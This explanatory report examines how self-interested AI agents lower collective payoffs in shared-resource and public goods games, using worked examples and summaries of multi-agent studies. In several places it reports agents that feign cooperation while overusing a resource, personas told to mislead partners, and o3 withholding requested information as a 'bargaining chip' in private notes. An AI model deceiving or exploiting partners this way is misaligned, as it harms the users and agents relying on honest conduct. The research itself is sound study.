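# How a minority of self-interested AI agents lowers collective payoffs in mixed groups

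## What one free-rider costs a group

A social dilemma is a situation in which each member of a group gains by not cooperating, yet all of them are worse off if nobody cooperates. A standard example is overfishing, where each boat profits from a bigger catch but the boats together empty the lake. The same problem now arises among AI agents, which are programs that act for a user, usually with a large language model choosing the actions. When agents with different users share a service or a budget, an agent that serves only its own user can earn more than its partners while the group earns less. The size of the group's loss depends on the game and on how the other agents respond.

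Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, describe an everyday version of the free-rider problem. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to the same rate-limited online service. An assistant can use the service aggressively for its user, or it can hold back to keep the service fast. If too many use it aggressively, the service throttles traffic and everyone waits longer. The assistants are anonymous to each other, have no way to agree on fair use, and act too often for their users to approve each request. An assistant that holds back takes the full loss from its restraint but gets only a small share of the benefit.

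AI agents can exhaust a shared resource without malfunctioning or meaning any harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for running agents across several organisations, describes agents that use up a shared credit for paid requests, although each behaves rationally for its own principal. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar case that has already happened, in which crawlers competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites and took some of the sites down with their traffic.

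### The public goods game

To put a number on the loss, researchers often turn to the public goods game, a standard tool of experimental economics. Each of n players receives an endowment e and decides how much of it to contribute to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r and divides the result equally among all players, contributors or not. A player i who contributes cᵢ then earns

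πᵢ = e − cᵢ + (r/n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The factor r lies between 1 and n. Because r is greater than 1, each point put in the pot becomes more than one point for the group, but because r is less than n, the contributor gets back only r/n of that point. So in a single round a player earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, while the group earns most when everybody contributes everything. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this payoff in *Corrupted by Reasoning* and note that its Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice, is for everybody to contribute nothing. In this game, cooperating means contributing, and defecting, or free-riding, means keeping the endowment and still collecting a share of the pot.

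Take four agents with 10 points each and a pot that doubles (n = 4, e = 10, r = 2). These are ordinary laboratory values. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) has them for one of the two pots in its game, which it bases on experiments by the economists Isaac and Walker from 1988, and Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, run the same game at ten times the stakes. If each agent either contributes all 10 points or none, there are five possible outcomes:

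| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each defector earns | The group earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | – | 80 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 70 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

The top two rows show the basic result. When all four agents contribute, the pot of 40 doubles to 80 and each agent receives 20. When one defects, the pot of 30 doubles to 60 and each agent receives 15, but the defector also keeps its own 10, for a total of 25. The defector gains 5 points, each of the other three loses 5, and the collective payoff (the sum of all members' earnings) drops from 80 to 70.

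Contributors earn even less as more agents defect. With two defectors, each contributor earns 10, the same as if nobody had contributed. With three, the last contributor earns 5, less than it would have earned with no cooperation at all.

The same steps work for any values. Under full cooperation, each member earns re. If one member withholds its endowment, the pot pays each member r(n − 1)e/n, which is re/n less than before. The defector also keeps e, so its net gain is e − re/n, or e(1 − r/n). The group's total falls by (r − 1)e, which is the combined loss of the other n − 1 members minus the defector's gain.

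Full cooperation gives the group n(r − 1)e more than universal defection, or (r − 1)e per member. One defector lowers the total by (r − 1)e, which is exactly 1/n of that gain, whatever the value of r. In the example, that is 10 points out of 40. With the settings that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues chose (seven agents, 20 tokens each, a factor of 1.6), and with all seven sharing one pot, a lone defector would gain about 15.4 tokens, and each of the others would lose about 4.6. The total would fall by 12 out of a possible 84, or one seventh.

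Willis and colleagues report their results as welfare efficiency, the collective payoff rescaled so that 0 is the worst total the game allows and 1 the best. One defector lowers efficiency from 1 to 0.75 in a group of four, and from 1 to 0.99 in a group of a hundred. The incentive to defect, however, grows with group size. If each agent has 10 points and the pot is doubled, defecting gains an agent 5 points in a group of four and 9.8 in a group of a hundred, where each of the others loses only 0.2.

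### Direct loss and follow-on loss

This arithmetic assumes that when one agent defects, the others don't change their contributions. The group's total payoff then falls by (r − 1)e, which is the direct loss. If the others see the lower payout and contribute less, the total falls further, and this additional drop is the follow-on loss.

In the example, four agents who always contribute would earn 800 points together over ten rounds. If one agent defects in every round and the other three keep contributing, the group earns 700, a direct loss of 100. If the three instead stop contributing after they see the defection in the first round, the group earns 70 points in that round and 40 in each of the other nine, for a total of 430. Of the 370 points lost, 100 are still direct loss and 270 are follow-on loss. The defector ends up with 115 points, which is more than the 105 each of its partners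 earns but far less than the 200 it would have earned if everyone had contributed.

The split gives a simple test for any reported collapse. In a linear public goods game, each contributed point adds the same amount to the total however many others contribute, so a single defector cannot by itself remove more than 1/n of the gain from cooperation. If a group of four loses most of that gain after one member turns selfish, either the other members reacted or the game is not linear. One agent's choice can determine the outcome for everybody in games where the benefit appears only if enough members contribute, or where a shared stock regrows only from what users leave behind. Whether cooperative members actually cut back, as conditional cooperators do when too few others contribute, depends on their behaviour and cannot be derived from a payoff formula.

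### How experimenters make an agent self-interested

A self-interested agent here means one that acts to raise its own payoff whatever the effect on the group. Experimenters create such agents in at least four ways, and the agents behave differently depending on the method.

The easiest way to make an agent self-interested is to prompt it. Willis and colleagues asked three language models to design strategies for the game and varied one word in the request, using "selfish" or "opportunistic" for one set of strategies and "altruistic" or "prosocial" for the other. Each model then translated its strategies into code, which played the games. Even the selfish strategies sometimes cooperated. Across every possible history of opponents' moves in a short four-player public goods game, they contributed between 8% and 14% of the time, depending on the model. One selfish strategy, from GPT-5.4 Mini,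 starts by defecting but contributes in the middle rounds if a majority of the others has kept contributing.

A prompt's wording can also be a poor guide to how agents behave. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave their agents one of three personas. The "neutral" persona aims only to maximise its own payoff, the "benevolent" one refrains from taking advantage of others, and the "deceptive" one misleads others for its own benefit. The neutral and deceptive personas are both self-interested by the definition above. In a repeated two-player dilemma where steady mutual cooperation earns each agent 3 points a round and mutual defection earns 1, pairs of neutral agents averaged 2.33 points each, more than benevolent pairs (1.90) or deceptive pairs (1.45). A study that used "neutral" as its selfish type would therefore reach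 milder conclusions than one that used "deceptive".

A second way is to replace an ordinary model with a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, without telling it to be selfish. In Li and Shirado's one-round public goods game, OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and its reasoning model o1 in 20. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also left any goal out of their prompts, and o1-mini contributed a quarter of its endowment or less in 69% of its decisions. But this method is unreliable. In Li and Shirado's trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 93 of 100 with its extended thinking switched on, while DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, contributed in only 23. These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may be a poor guide to current ones. Li and Shirado also stress that reasoning models don't defect unconditionally,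 since their choices vary with the stakes and with what the others do.

Replacing one GPT-4o with one o1 in the 100-point game lowers the expected contribution by 76 points, so the group's expected direct loss is also 76 points. Treating o1 as a full defector would put both figures at 100, overstating the direct damage and understating the rest.

Training is the third route. Piche and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train open language models in two-player dilemmas, updating each agent on its own reward alone. The models drifted towards greedy play in all three games, including one in which the researchers had relabelled "cooperate" and "defect" as A and B so that the models would not simply recognise the game. The paper also defines a variant that changes only the reward, giving each agent the sum of everyone's rewards. An agent's self-interest can also fall between these two extremes.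 *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), from the earlier literature on small learning agents, uses a measure of concern for others from social psychology and lets it vary from agent to agent.

Finally, an experimenter can fix an agent's behaviour in advance. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) describes earlier work by Hughes and colleagues, who created defectors by making some agents unable to contribute. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) came close to scripting language models. They gave one agent in four a turn-by-turn plan, such as taking 25 units of a shared stock every turn until nothing was left, and had another model revise the rest of the plan as the game went on. However, their "uncooperative" category includes a punisher that takes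 a modest share until another agent exceeds a limit and then takes 40 units a turn, which is not really free-riding in the usual sense.

A scripted defector makes it easiest to separate the two kinds of loss, because it does the same thing whatever happens and any further change must come from the others. It is also the least realistic option, and it excludes the possibility that the cooperators lead the defector to cooperate, which is one of the more interesting outcomes. A prompted or trained agent can respond, so its behaviour may shift during the game, and the measured loss then mixes its reactions with everyone else's.

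### Which group to compare with

The amount by which a self-interested member reduces the collective payoff is the difference between a mixed group, which has both cooperative and self-interested members, and a uniform group of the same size made up only of the same cooperative agents. Other comparisons can give a completely different answer. Comparing the defector with its partners (25 points against 15) shows who earned more but nothing about the collective payoff. Comparing the mixed group with a group of defectors (70 against 40) makes the mixed group look successful.

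The effect of a free-rider has to be measured against a fully cooperative group of the same agents, because cooperative agents often fall far short of the best possible payoff. In the shared-resource game that Kulshreshtha and colleagues used, cooperative groups of GPT-4.1-mini sustained the resource for all 12 rounds and collected 120 units per agent, while cooperative groups of Llama 3.3 70B collected about 51. Cooperative groups of Mistral-7B exhausted the resource after one round with 20 units per agent, and they collected the same 20 when one member was uncooperative. The uncooperative member therefore didn't lower the Mistral groups' payoff, though a comparison with the theoretical best would make it seem responsible for the shortfall.

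Group size is easier to overlook. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues let four agents settle into sustainable use of a common resource, then added a newcomer whose prompt told it to pursue only its own profit. This is a natural way to test a community's norms, but it also increases the group from four to five. In the public goods example, if a fifth agent joins and contributes nothing, the doubled pot of 80 is split five ways. The four contributors get 16 each and the newcomer gets 26, for a group total of 90. Five cooperators would have earned 100, so the free-rider lowered the total by 10, but comparing the total with the 80 earned by the original four would make it look as if the free-rider had added 10.

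## Four views of what a self-interested minority does

Researchers agree that a free-rider harms its group to some degree, but they disagree about how far the harm spreads and what causes it. Some argue that one or two defectors are enough to ruin a cooperative group. A second group thinks the outcome depends mainly on the game and how many members are selfish, and a third thinks it depends mainly on the rules under which the agents interact. A fourth doubts that self-interest is the main problem.

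The same people often hold more than one of these positions. Willis and colleagues measure how the loss varies with the game and the share of selfish agents, and conclude that large deployments will need institutions to support cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues document free-riding among reasoning models, and David Guzman Piedrahita also co-wrote two of the works below that seek a remedy in better rules.

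### A few defectors are enough

On this view, a cooperative group has no good response to a defector. If the others keep cooperating, the direct loss continues every round, and if they stop, the group suffers the follow-on loss as well.

A defector can also be hard to spot. Kulshreshtha and colleagues describe agents that cooperate at first to build credibility, then gradually overuse a shared resource while still sounding cooperative. In their tests, though, openly greedy agents emptied the stock faster than deceptive ones. They also list panic buying as an uncooperative behaviour, in which an agent grabs early because it expects others to, and so causes the shortage it expected. An agent can do this without a selfish goal if it has a reason to distrust its partners, and one visible defector could give it that reason.

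The most recent support comes from *Social Priors* (2026), in which one antisocial agent replaced a cooperative one in a fishing group of five. Five cooperative agents could sustain the fishery, but no group with an antisocial agent lasted the full 12 months. In one run, the antisocial agent overfished and then, when its partners challenged it, agreed to a limit for the next month.

Li and Shirado found that cooperative agents begin to follow self-interested ones. In their mixed groups, GPT-4o cooperated less and less as it played with the reasoning model o1. The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. A user who compared agents within a single group would therefore pick o1, the free-rider. Nobody had told o1 to be selfish, so a group might gain its first free-rider just because one user switched models.

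However, the evidence for the two halves comes from different games. One agent can empty a lake even if nobody copies it, so a collapsed fishery doesn't show that defection spreads. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, the partners did contribute less, but o1 also contributed more when it played with GPT-4o. Li and Shirado judge the downward influence to be stronger.

### The game and the numbers decide

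*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger positive influence in groups where different models shared a resource. The better models led the weaker ones to behave similarly, which suggests that a cooperative majority can improve the rest.

But nobody had made the weaker models selfish. Curvo and colleagues suggest that agents may fail to sustain a resource because they can't predict the long-term consequences of their actions. An agent that overfishes by mistake has good reason to copy a partner that does better, while one that profits from overfishing doesn't, so the result is better evidence about incompetent agents than about deliberate free-riders.

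In Willis and colleagues' view, the harm that selfish agents do depends on the game. They chose three games with different structures: a public goods game, a shared stock that regrows, and a threshold game, in which everyone benefits once enough members contribute. In the threshold game, contributions beyond the required number add nothing, so the group earns most when some members keep their money, and a selfish minority can raise the collective payoff. Groups using strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 did well in this game with only about 40% cooperative members.

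A self-interested minority's effect also depends on how much defection the cooperators tolerate. In a group of four, if each cooperator contributes only when all three others did so in the previous round, a single defector ends cooperation for good. If each requires only one other contributor, two cooperators can keep contributing alongside two defectors. Willis and colleagues use rules of both kinds as reference points for the strategies that language models write. In the public goods game, the cooperative strategies of Google's Gemini model came closest to the strict rule, and those of the Claude and GPT models were nearer to the lenient one.

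Payoffs fell for all three models as the selfish share grew. Willis and colleagues ask developers to meet a fairly modest standard. A model's cooperative strategies should do well when they are in the majority, and payoffs should decline gradually as that majority shrinks.

### The rules matter more than the agents

Another response is to stop relying on the agents' good character. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that cooperative prompts and cooperative training work only where well-meaning users and developers apply them. Under competition, agents that learn to raise their own payoff in one-off dilemmas tend to end up defecting. In the paper's one-off games without special rules, all the models defected throughout. If agents behave this way, a designer can't do much about the number of selfish members but can still change the rules.

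The aim is to set rules under which even a purely selfish agent does best by cooperating. A contract does this with side payments. In the four-agent example, a contract that makes a defector give 2 points to each of its three partners turns the defector's gain of 5 into a loss of 1.

A mediator is a third party that agents can authorize to decide for them, and it announces in advance how it will act. It might contribute on its clients' behalf only if all four agents have signed up, and otherwise contribute nothing, so that an agent that stays out has nobody to exploit.

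Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, reputation systems and repeated play can each make cooperation an equilibrium among selfish agents. With language models, contracts and mediators worked best, but cooperation from repeated play dropped sharply when partners kept changing.

Their argument looks strongest when successful agents multiply. Willis and colleagues simulated users who copy whichever setup earns more, and selfish agents took over the larger groups. Those agents were anonymous and had no contracts or mediators. Under the mechanisms in *CoopEval*, pressure to earn more instead made cooperation more common. Selection for higher earnings can therefore spread either selfishness or cooperation, depending on which one the rules reward.

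In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues extend the argument beyond selfish agents. They argue that even agents who behave well individually can produce unsafe results when they share finite resources, so researchers should study agent systems as governed systems.

Somebody has to enforce the rules, though. The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), which outlines a project by the psychologist Sydney Levine and the economic psychologist Michael Muthukrishna, draws on research with people to point out that enforcement is also a cooperation problem, because punishing a defector usually leaves the punisher worse off. Sanctions can also keep harmful norms in place. Some groups may have few members willing to punish. In Li and Shirado's tests, o1 punished norm-breakers less than GPT-4o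 did. Contracts and mediators avoid this problem, but someone has to set them up. For example, the anonymous assistants that crowd a rate-limited service can't sign a contract unless the service's operator provides one.

### Self-interest is not the main problem

People acting in good faith also cause traffic jams, bank runs and depleted fisheries. Levine and Muthukrishna's project for the Centre for Human Progress applies this observation to AI agents, which can each serve their user faithfully and still produce outcomes that nobody wanted. The Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a related concern that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to bad results for the whole system.

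*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks such as sharing a computing budget or placing a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Many of the failures had little to do with greed. Some agents never acted, and others placed the group order before reading a partner's request.

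In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the conflict of interest. Their agents lost nothing by sharing information and were told to maximise the whole group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 still reached only 17% of the best possible result. It withheld information its partners had asked for and called it a bargaining chip in its private notes, although withholding earned it nothing. If a group can do this badly when no agent gains by defecting, keeping selfish agents out won't be enough to make groups work well.

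This dispute is partly about what "self-interested" means. In this report, an agent that pursues its own user's request regardless of the effect on others counts as self-interested, even if it seems faithful to that user. Some of the agents Paliskara and colleagues observed would qualify, such as those that overrode other users' requests. Their comparison also changes more than one thing at once, because the single agent both serves everyone and receives everyone's requests directly.

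The results of Yadav and colleagues are harder to attribute to self-interest, since a purely selfish agent would have had no reason to withhold information. But it would have had no reason to share it either, and a small bonus for each piece shared greatly improved o3's results. So private payoffs made a difference even in an experiment meant to remove their influence.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement arises because one defection does more harm in some games than in others. A single greedy agent may be enough to empty a shared stock but not to ruin a linear public goods game, so a dramatic result in one doesn't establish what happens in the other. Sorting the studies by game may resolve some of the apparent conflict between them.

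If cooperators withdraw quickly after an agent defects, most of the damage may come from their withdrawal, and the sensible remedy may be to make them more tolerant. If they never withdraw, the group keeps more of its earnings, but the defector has no reason to change. Some evidence suggests that a defector can start cooperating, as o1 partly did among GPT-4o agents.

Group size matters too, and the evidence that a few defectors suffice comes from very small groups. Kulshreshtha and colleagues and Li and Shirado used four agents, and *Social Priors* used five, so one defector made up a quarter or a fifth of the group. One defector in a hundred might do far less harm. But a group of a hundred is more likely to contain a defector, and each member has less influence on what the others do. Willis and colleagues found that larger groups carried a greater risk of poor outcomes, at least when users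 could copy the most successful agents.

It is also unclear whether talk can contain a free-rider or the group needs binding rules. Letting agents talk is easy, but a deceptive agent can use talk to make false promises, such as a promise of restraint next month. Contracts and mediators can enforce an agent's promises. But a rule that improves results doesn't prove that selfishness caused the trouble. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from placing a group order until they had read their messages, many orders that had previously failed succeeded because the rule fixed a timing problem.

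The last disagreement is about whether the games resemble real deployments. Paliskara and colleagues criticize earlier studies of cooperation for scoring a game payoff instead of a tangible outcome for a user. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their agents choose between only two actions, follow fixed strategies and cannot communicate, and Kulshreshtha and colleagues list simple environments and small groups among their own limitations. Real shared resources can be quite different. Paliskara and colleagues give the example of a tool from the delivery company DoorDash that lets several people's agents add items to one group cart. Those agents might be able to message each other, and their users can complain about the order. But the order has no built-in score, so someone has to decide how much a problem such as a missing side dish matters before anyone can measure how much a selfish agent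 harmed the group.

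## How the cost of one defector depends on the game

In the linear public goods game, one defector removes 1/n of the gain from cooperation. The effect differs in other games, and in some a defector raises the total payoff. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained learning agents on tasks built around three classic two-player games that show this range of effects. The table gives the two players' combined payoff.

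| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Chicken | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 2 | 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gains 2 points and its partner loses 3, so the pair loses 1. In chicken, where the worst outcome comes when neither player gives way, the defector gains 2 and its partner loses 1, so the pair gains 1. In the stag hunt, cooperation works only if both players take part. A defector plays safe and gets 2 points instead of 4, its partner gets nothing, and the pair loses 6 of its 8 points.

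The effect of the partner's reaction also depends on the game. If the partner starts defecting too, the pair loses another 3 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 7 in chicken. In the stag hunt, the pair gains 2 because the partner stops wasting effort on a hunt that can't succeed.

### Games with a threshold

In the threshold game of Willis and colleagues, each player has one point to keep or contribute. If at least m players contribute, everybody receives a benefit k, including those who kept their point. Willis and colleagues set m to half the group and k to 2. A group of four therefore needs two contributors:

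| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each defector earns | The group earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |

Starting from full cooperation, the first defector raises the total from 8 to 9 and the second raises it to 10, because each keeps a point the group didn't need. A third defector leaves too few contributors to meet the threshold, which lowers the total by 7. The last contributor and the two earlier defectors lose 2 each, and the new defector loses 1 because it keeps its point but loses the benefit.

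A self-interested agent would therefore contribute if it knew that its point was decisive. But the players in this game can't communicate, and they see only how many others cooperated in the previous round. An agent gives up 1 point to contribute and gains 2 if its contribution is decisive, so contributing is worthwhile only if the agent thinks it is more likely than not to be decisive. If several agents each expect someone else to contribute, the group fails, which leaves all of them worse off.

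Spare contributors protect the group's benefit at a small loss in payoff. With three contributors instead of two, the group earns 9 instead of 10, but it can lose one contributor and still get the benefit.

In the threshold game, the damage one defector can do grows with the size of the group. A group of 100 with a threshold of 50 earns 250 points when exactly 50 members contribute and 51 when 49 do. One agent's choice can lower the group's total by 199 points because every member loses the benefit. In the linear game, the direct loss from one defector does not depend on group size.

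The position of the threshold matters just as much. If the group of four needed all four contributors, the first defector would keep its 1 point, the other three would get nothing, and the total would fall by 7 points, from 8 to 1. Under the lower threshold, the same defection raises the total by 1 point.

### A shared stock that regrows

In the common-pool game of Willis and colleagues, each of n players takes a share of a stock S every round. A cooperator takes S/(2n) and a defector takes twice as much, S/n. The amount left over, R, then regrows to

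R + 2R × (1 − R/K)

where K is the most the resource can hold. The stock can't exceed K, and it starts there. For a group of four, K is 16.

If every player cooperates, each takes 2 units in the first round, so the group harvests 8 and leaves 8 in the stock. The remaining stock grows by 2 × 8 × (1 − 8/16) = 8 units, which returns it to 16 and lets the group harvest 8 again in every later round.

Now suppose one player always defects and the other three always cooperate. In the first round, the defector takes 4 and the others take 2 each, for a harvest of 10. That leaves 6 units, which grow by 2 × 6 × (1 − 6/16) = 7.5, so the second round starts with 13.5 units instead of 16. The same steps give the later rounds:

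| Round | Stock | Defector takes | Each cooperator takes | Group harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 13.50 | 3.38 | 1.69 | 8.44 |
| 3 | 11.98 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 7.49 |
| 5 | 10.22 | 2.55 | 1.28 | 6.39 |
| 10 | 8.38 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 5.24 |
| 13 | 7.91 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 4.94 |
| 20 | 7.40 | 1.85 | 0.93 | 4.63 |
| Long run | 7.11 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 4.44 |

The long-run values follow from the regrowth formula. The group leaves 3/8 of the stock each round, so the stock holds steady when the remainder R grows back to 8R/3. With K = 16, that happens when R is 8/3 and the stock regrows to 64/9, or about 7.11.

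Even the defector eventually harvests less than the 2 units a round it would have had under full cooperation, but this first happens in round 13. Over the 20 rounds that Willis and colleagues use, the defector collects about 46 units instead of 40. Each cooperator collects about 23, and the group's total falls from 160 to about 115. The defector's running total would drop below its total under full cooperation only after about 50 rounds, so a short trial makes overuse look profitable.

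A second defector destroys the stock. The group then takes 12 units in the first round and leaves 4, which regrow to 10 for the second. The third and fourth rounds start with about 6.7 and 4.7. With two defectors, the group leaves a quarter of the stock each round, and that remainder regrows to less than three times its size, so each round starts with less than three quarters of the previous round's stock. Over 20 rounds, the group collects about 37 units and each defector about 12.5. An agent that sees the first defector doing well and copies it would cut its own total from 23 to 12.5.

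The same reasoning gives a general limit on defection. If a share c of the group cooperates, the group leaves c/2 of the stock, and the stock survives only if three times that amount is more than the stock before the harvest, which requires c to be above two thirds. When c is above two thirds, the long-run harvest falls short of the full-cooperation harvest by a fraction of 4 × (1/c − 1)². The loss is 0.04% when 1% of members defect, about 5% when 10% defect, 25% when 20% defect and 73% when 30% defect.

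By this formula, a lone defector in a group of 100 does very little harm, but nothing in the game discourages defecting. The stock stays near its maximum, and the defector takes twice as much as a cooperator throughout the game.

These results depend on how much the defector takes. In the group of four, it takes a quarter of the stock each round. If it took 30%, the group would leave less than a third of the stock, and this one agent would eventually exhaust the resource. Two fishing experiments can therefore give different results on whether a single overuser causes a collapse just because one allows slightly larger catches.

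### Coordination games

In a stag hunt, players can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. In the version that *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) gives to four language-model agents, each gets 10 points if all four hunt the stag. If any agent hunts a hare instead, the stag hunters get nothing and each hare hunter gets 3. One defector therefore cuts the group's total from 40 points to 3, which is less than the 12 it would earn if all four hunted hares.

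The defector also loses, because it gets 3 points instead of 10. A stag hunt is therefore not a social dilemma in the strict sense, and an agent that cares only about its own score should cooperate if it trusts the others. In this four-agent game, such an agent should hunt the stag if it sees at least a 30% chance that all three partners will. Larger groups need more trust. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses ten agents, with 20 points each for a successful hunt and 12 for a hare. An agent needs to be at least 60% sure that all nine others will hunt. If those nine decide independently, each has to be about 95% likely to hunt.

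In such games, an agent can do harm by being cautious, and one that cares about others can do a lot of good. Peysakhovich and Lerer showed this in an earlier study of small learning agents, *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017). Two agents choose between hunting and foraging. Each gets 2 if both hunt, 1 if it forages, and g if it hunts alone, and the researchers vary g.

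Suppose the stag injures a lone hunter, so g is −2. If an agent thinks its partner will hunt with probability p, hunting yields 2p − 2(1 − p) points on average. That is more than the safe 1 point from foraging only if p is above 75%. If two agents both start with p below 75%, they will both forage, see each other forage, and lower p further.

If one agent gives its partner's payoff the same weight as its own, it values each outcome at the average of the two payoffs. Foraging while the partner hunts is then worth −0.5 to it instead of 1, because the partner is injured. Hunting alone is also worth −0.5, since the partner still gets 1 point from foraging. With these values, hunting is the better choice once p exceeds 37.5%. The prosocial agent therefore keeps hunting even when it is less sure that its partner will hunt, and the partner learns that hunting is safe. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved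 that raising either agent's concern for the other widens the range of starting beliefs from which both learn to hunt. In their simulations, one prosocial agent helped a pair almost as much as two did.

This worked less well in larger groups. With five agents on a star-shaped network, where one central agent plays with each of the others, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the odds of a good outcome. But when all five played with each other, one prosocial agent made little difference. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a game in which the lowest effort in the group determines everybody's reward, and the agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial. They warn that a prosocial agent can be a poor choice outside stag hunts, because a partner in a social dilemma may exploit it.

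In a stag hunt, a group that cooperates well has more to lose from one bad member than a group that never cooperated. In the two-player version in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), less risk-averse agents learned to hunt together and earned a combined return near 60, while the most risk-averse pairs earned about 20. When the researchers made a partner behave erratically, the stag hunters' returns dropped sharply and the cautious agents' returns barely changed.

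### Mixed preferences among learning agents

If a game rewards a mixture of behaviour, a group of identical altruists may not be the best group for it. Kevin McKee and colleagues studied this in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*. They trained populations of 30 small learning agents, which played in groups of five, and expressed each agent's concern for others as an angle. An agent at 0 degrees aims only for its own reward, one at 45 degrees aims for equal rewards, and one at 90 degrees aims for all the reward to go to others.

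Agents in both tasks earned points by collecting apples. In the harvest task, apples grew in separate patches, and a patch died permanently once an agent took its last apple. In the cleaning task, apples grew only while agents kept a nearby river clean, and they had to leave the orchard to do so. The table shows the average collective return.

| Population | Harvest task | Cleaning task |
|---|---|---|
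| Uniform, 0 degrees | 588 | −10 |
| Uniform, 45 degrees | 666 | 1 |
| Uniform, 90 degrees | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, average 45 degrees | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, average 75 degrees | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Uniformly altruistic groups did best in the harvest task, where the group mainly needs restraint. In the cleaning task, the best mixture earned more than three times as much as the uniformly altruistic groups. McKee and colleagues explain that even when all agents want others to have the reward, somebody still has to collect it. Most of the altruists specialised in helping, while a few collected nearly all the apples. Because the collective return doesn't reflect this inequality, the researchers also compared median returns, which were higher for the mixed populations in both tasks.

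This result supports including selfish members less than it may seem to. The best mixture consisted of agents that cared strongly about others, to slightly different degrees, and hardly any would have been close to selfish. McKee and colleagues also didn't train a uniform population at 75 degrees, so the gain might come from the lower average and not from the variety. At 45 degrees, where they trained both kinds, the mixed and uniform populations had similar results.

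The cleaning task has a natural division of labour, since a group in which everybody cleans collects no apples. But a group can also have too few cleaners. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), current frontier models started out cleaning but increasingly left it to others over successive trials. Each agent saw only its own apples, so it could easily credit a good result to its harvesting and overlook the cleaning that had made it possible.

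Madhushani and colleagues later trained a selfish agent to do as well as it could against partners with varied preferences. It learned to adjust to its partner in the stag hunt and chicken, but in the prisoner's dilemma it learned to play the same way with every partner. Whether a selfish agent responds to cooperative partners may therefore depend on the game as well as the agent.

### Selfish and altruistic drivers

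In road traffic, a mixed group can do worse than an entirely selfish one. In research on this effect, selfish drivers take the route that is quickest for them, while altruistic drivers also count the delay their car causes everyone else. If all drivers are altruistic, total delay is as low as possible.

Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, give an example with two equal groups of drivers and three roads. With simple numbers, it works like this:

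- The long road always takes 2 hours.
- The busy road takes 1 hour when one group's worth of cars uses it and 2 hours when both groups do.
- The quick road always takes 1 hour, but only the second group has access to it.

If everybody is selfish, the first group takes the busy road and the second takes the quick road, and each trip lasts 1 hour. Now suppose the first group becomes altruistic. On the busy road, each of them travels for 1 hour and delays other drivers by 1 hour in total, so they count it as 2 hours, the same as the long road. If they switch to the long road to relieve congestion, the selfish drivers move onto the busy road and fill it up again. The selfish drivers still take 1 hour, the altruists now take 2, and the quick road is empty. The combined time for one trip from each group rises from 2 hours to 3.

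The altruists in this example have no reason to prefer either road, so they might also stay where they are. But if the long road took 1.9 hours, they would all switch, and the total would be 2.9.

This can also happen when all drivers can use all roads, as in an example from Brown and Marden's *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019). Two ordinary routes each have one stretch that gets congested and one that doesn't, and a shortcut connects the two congested stretches. A separate bypass always takes 3 units of time. When all drivers are selfish, they split evenly between the ordinary routes and each trip takes 2. The example then adds tolls that charge drivers for the delay they cause, but half the drivers ignore them. The drivers who respond to the tolls take the bypass. The others use the shortcut to drive along both congested stretches, which are then exactly as full as before.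 Their trips still take 2, so total delay across all drivers rises from 4 to 5.

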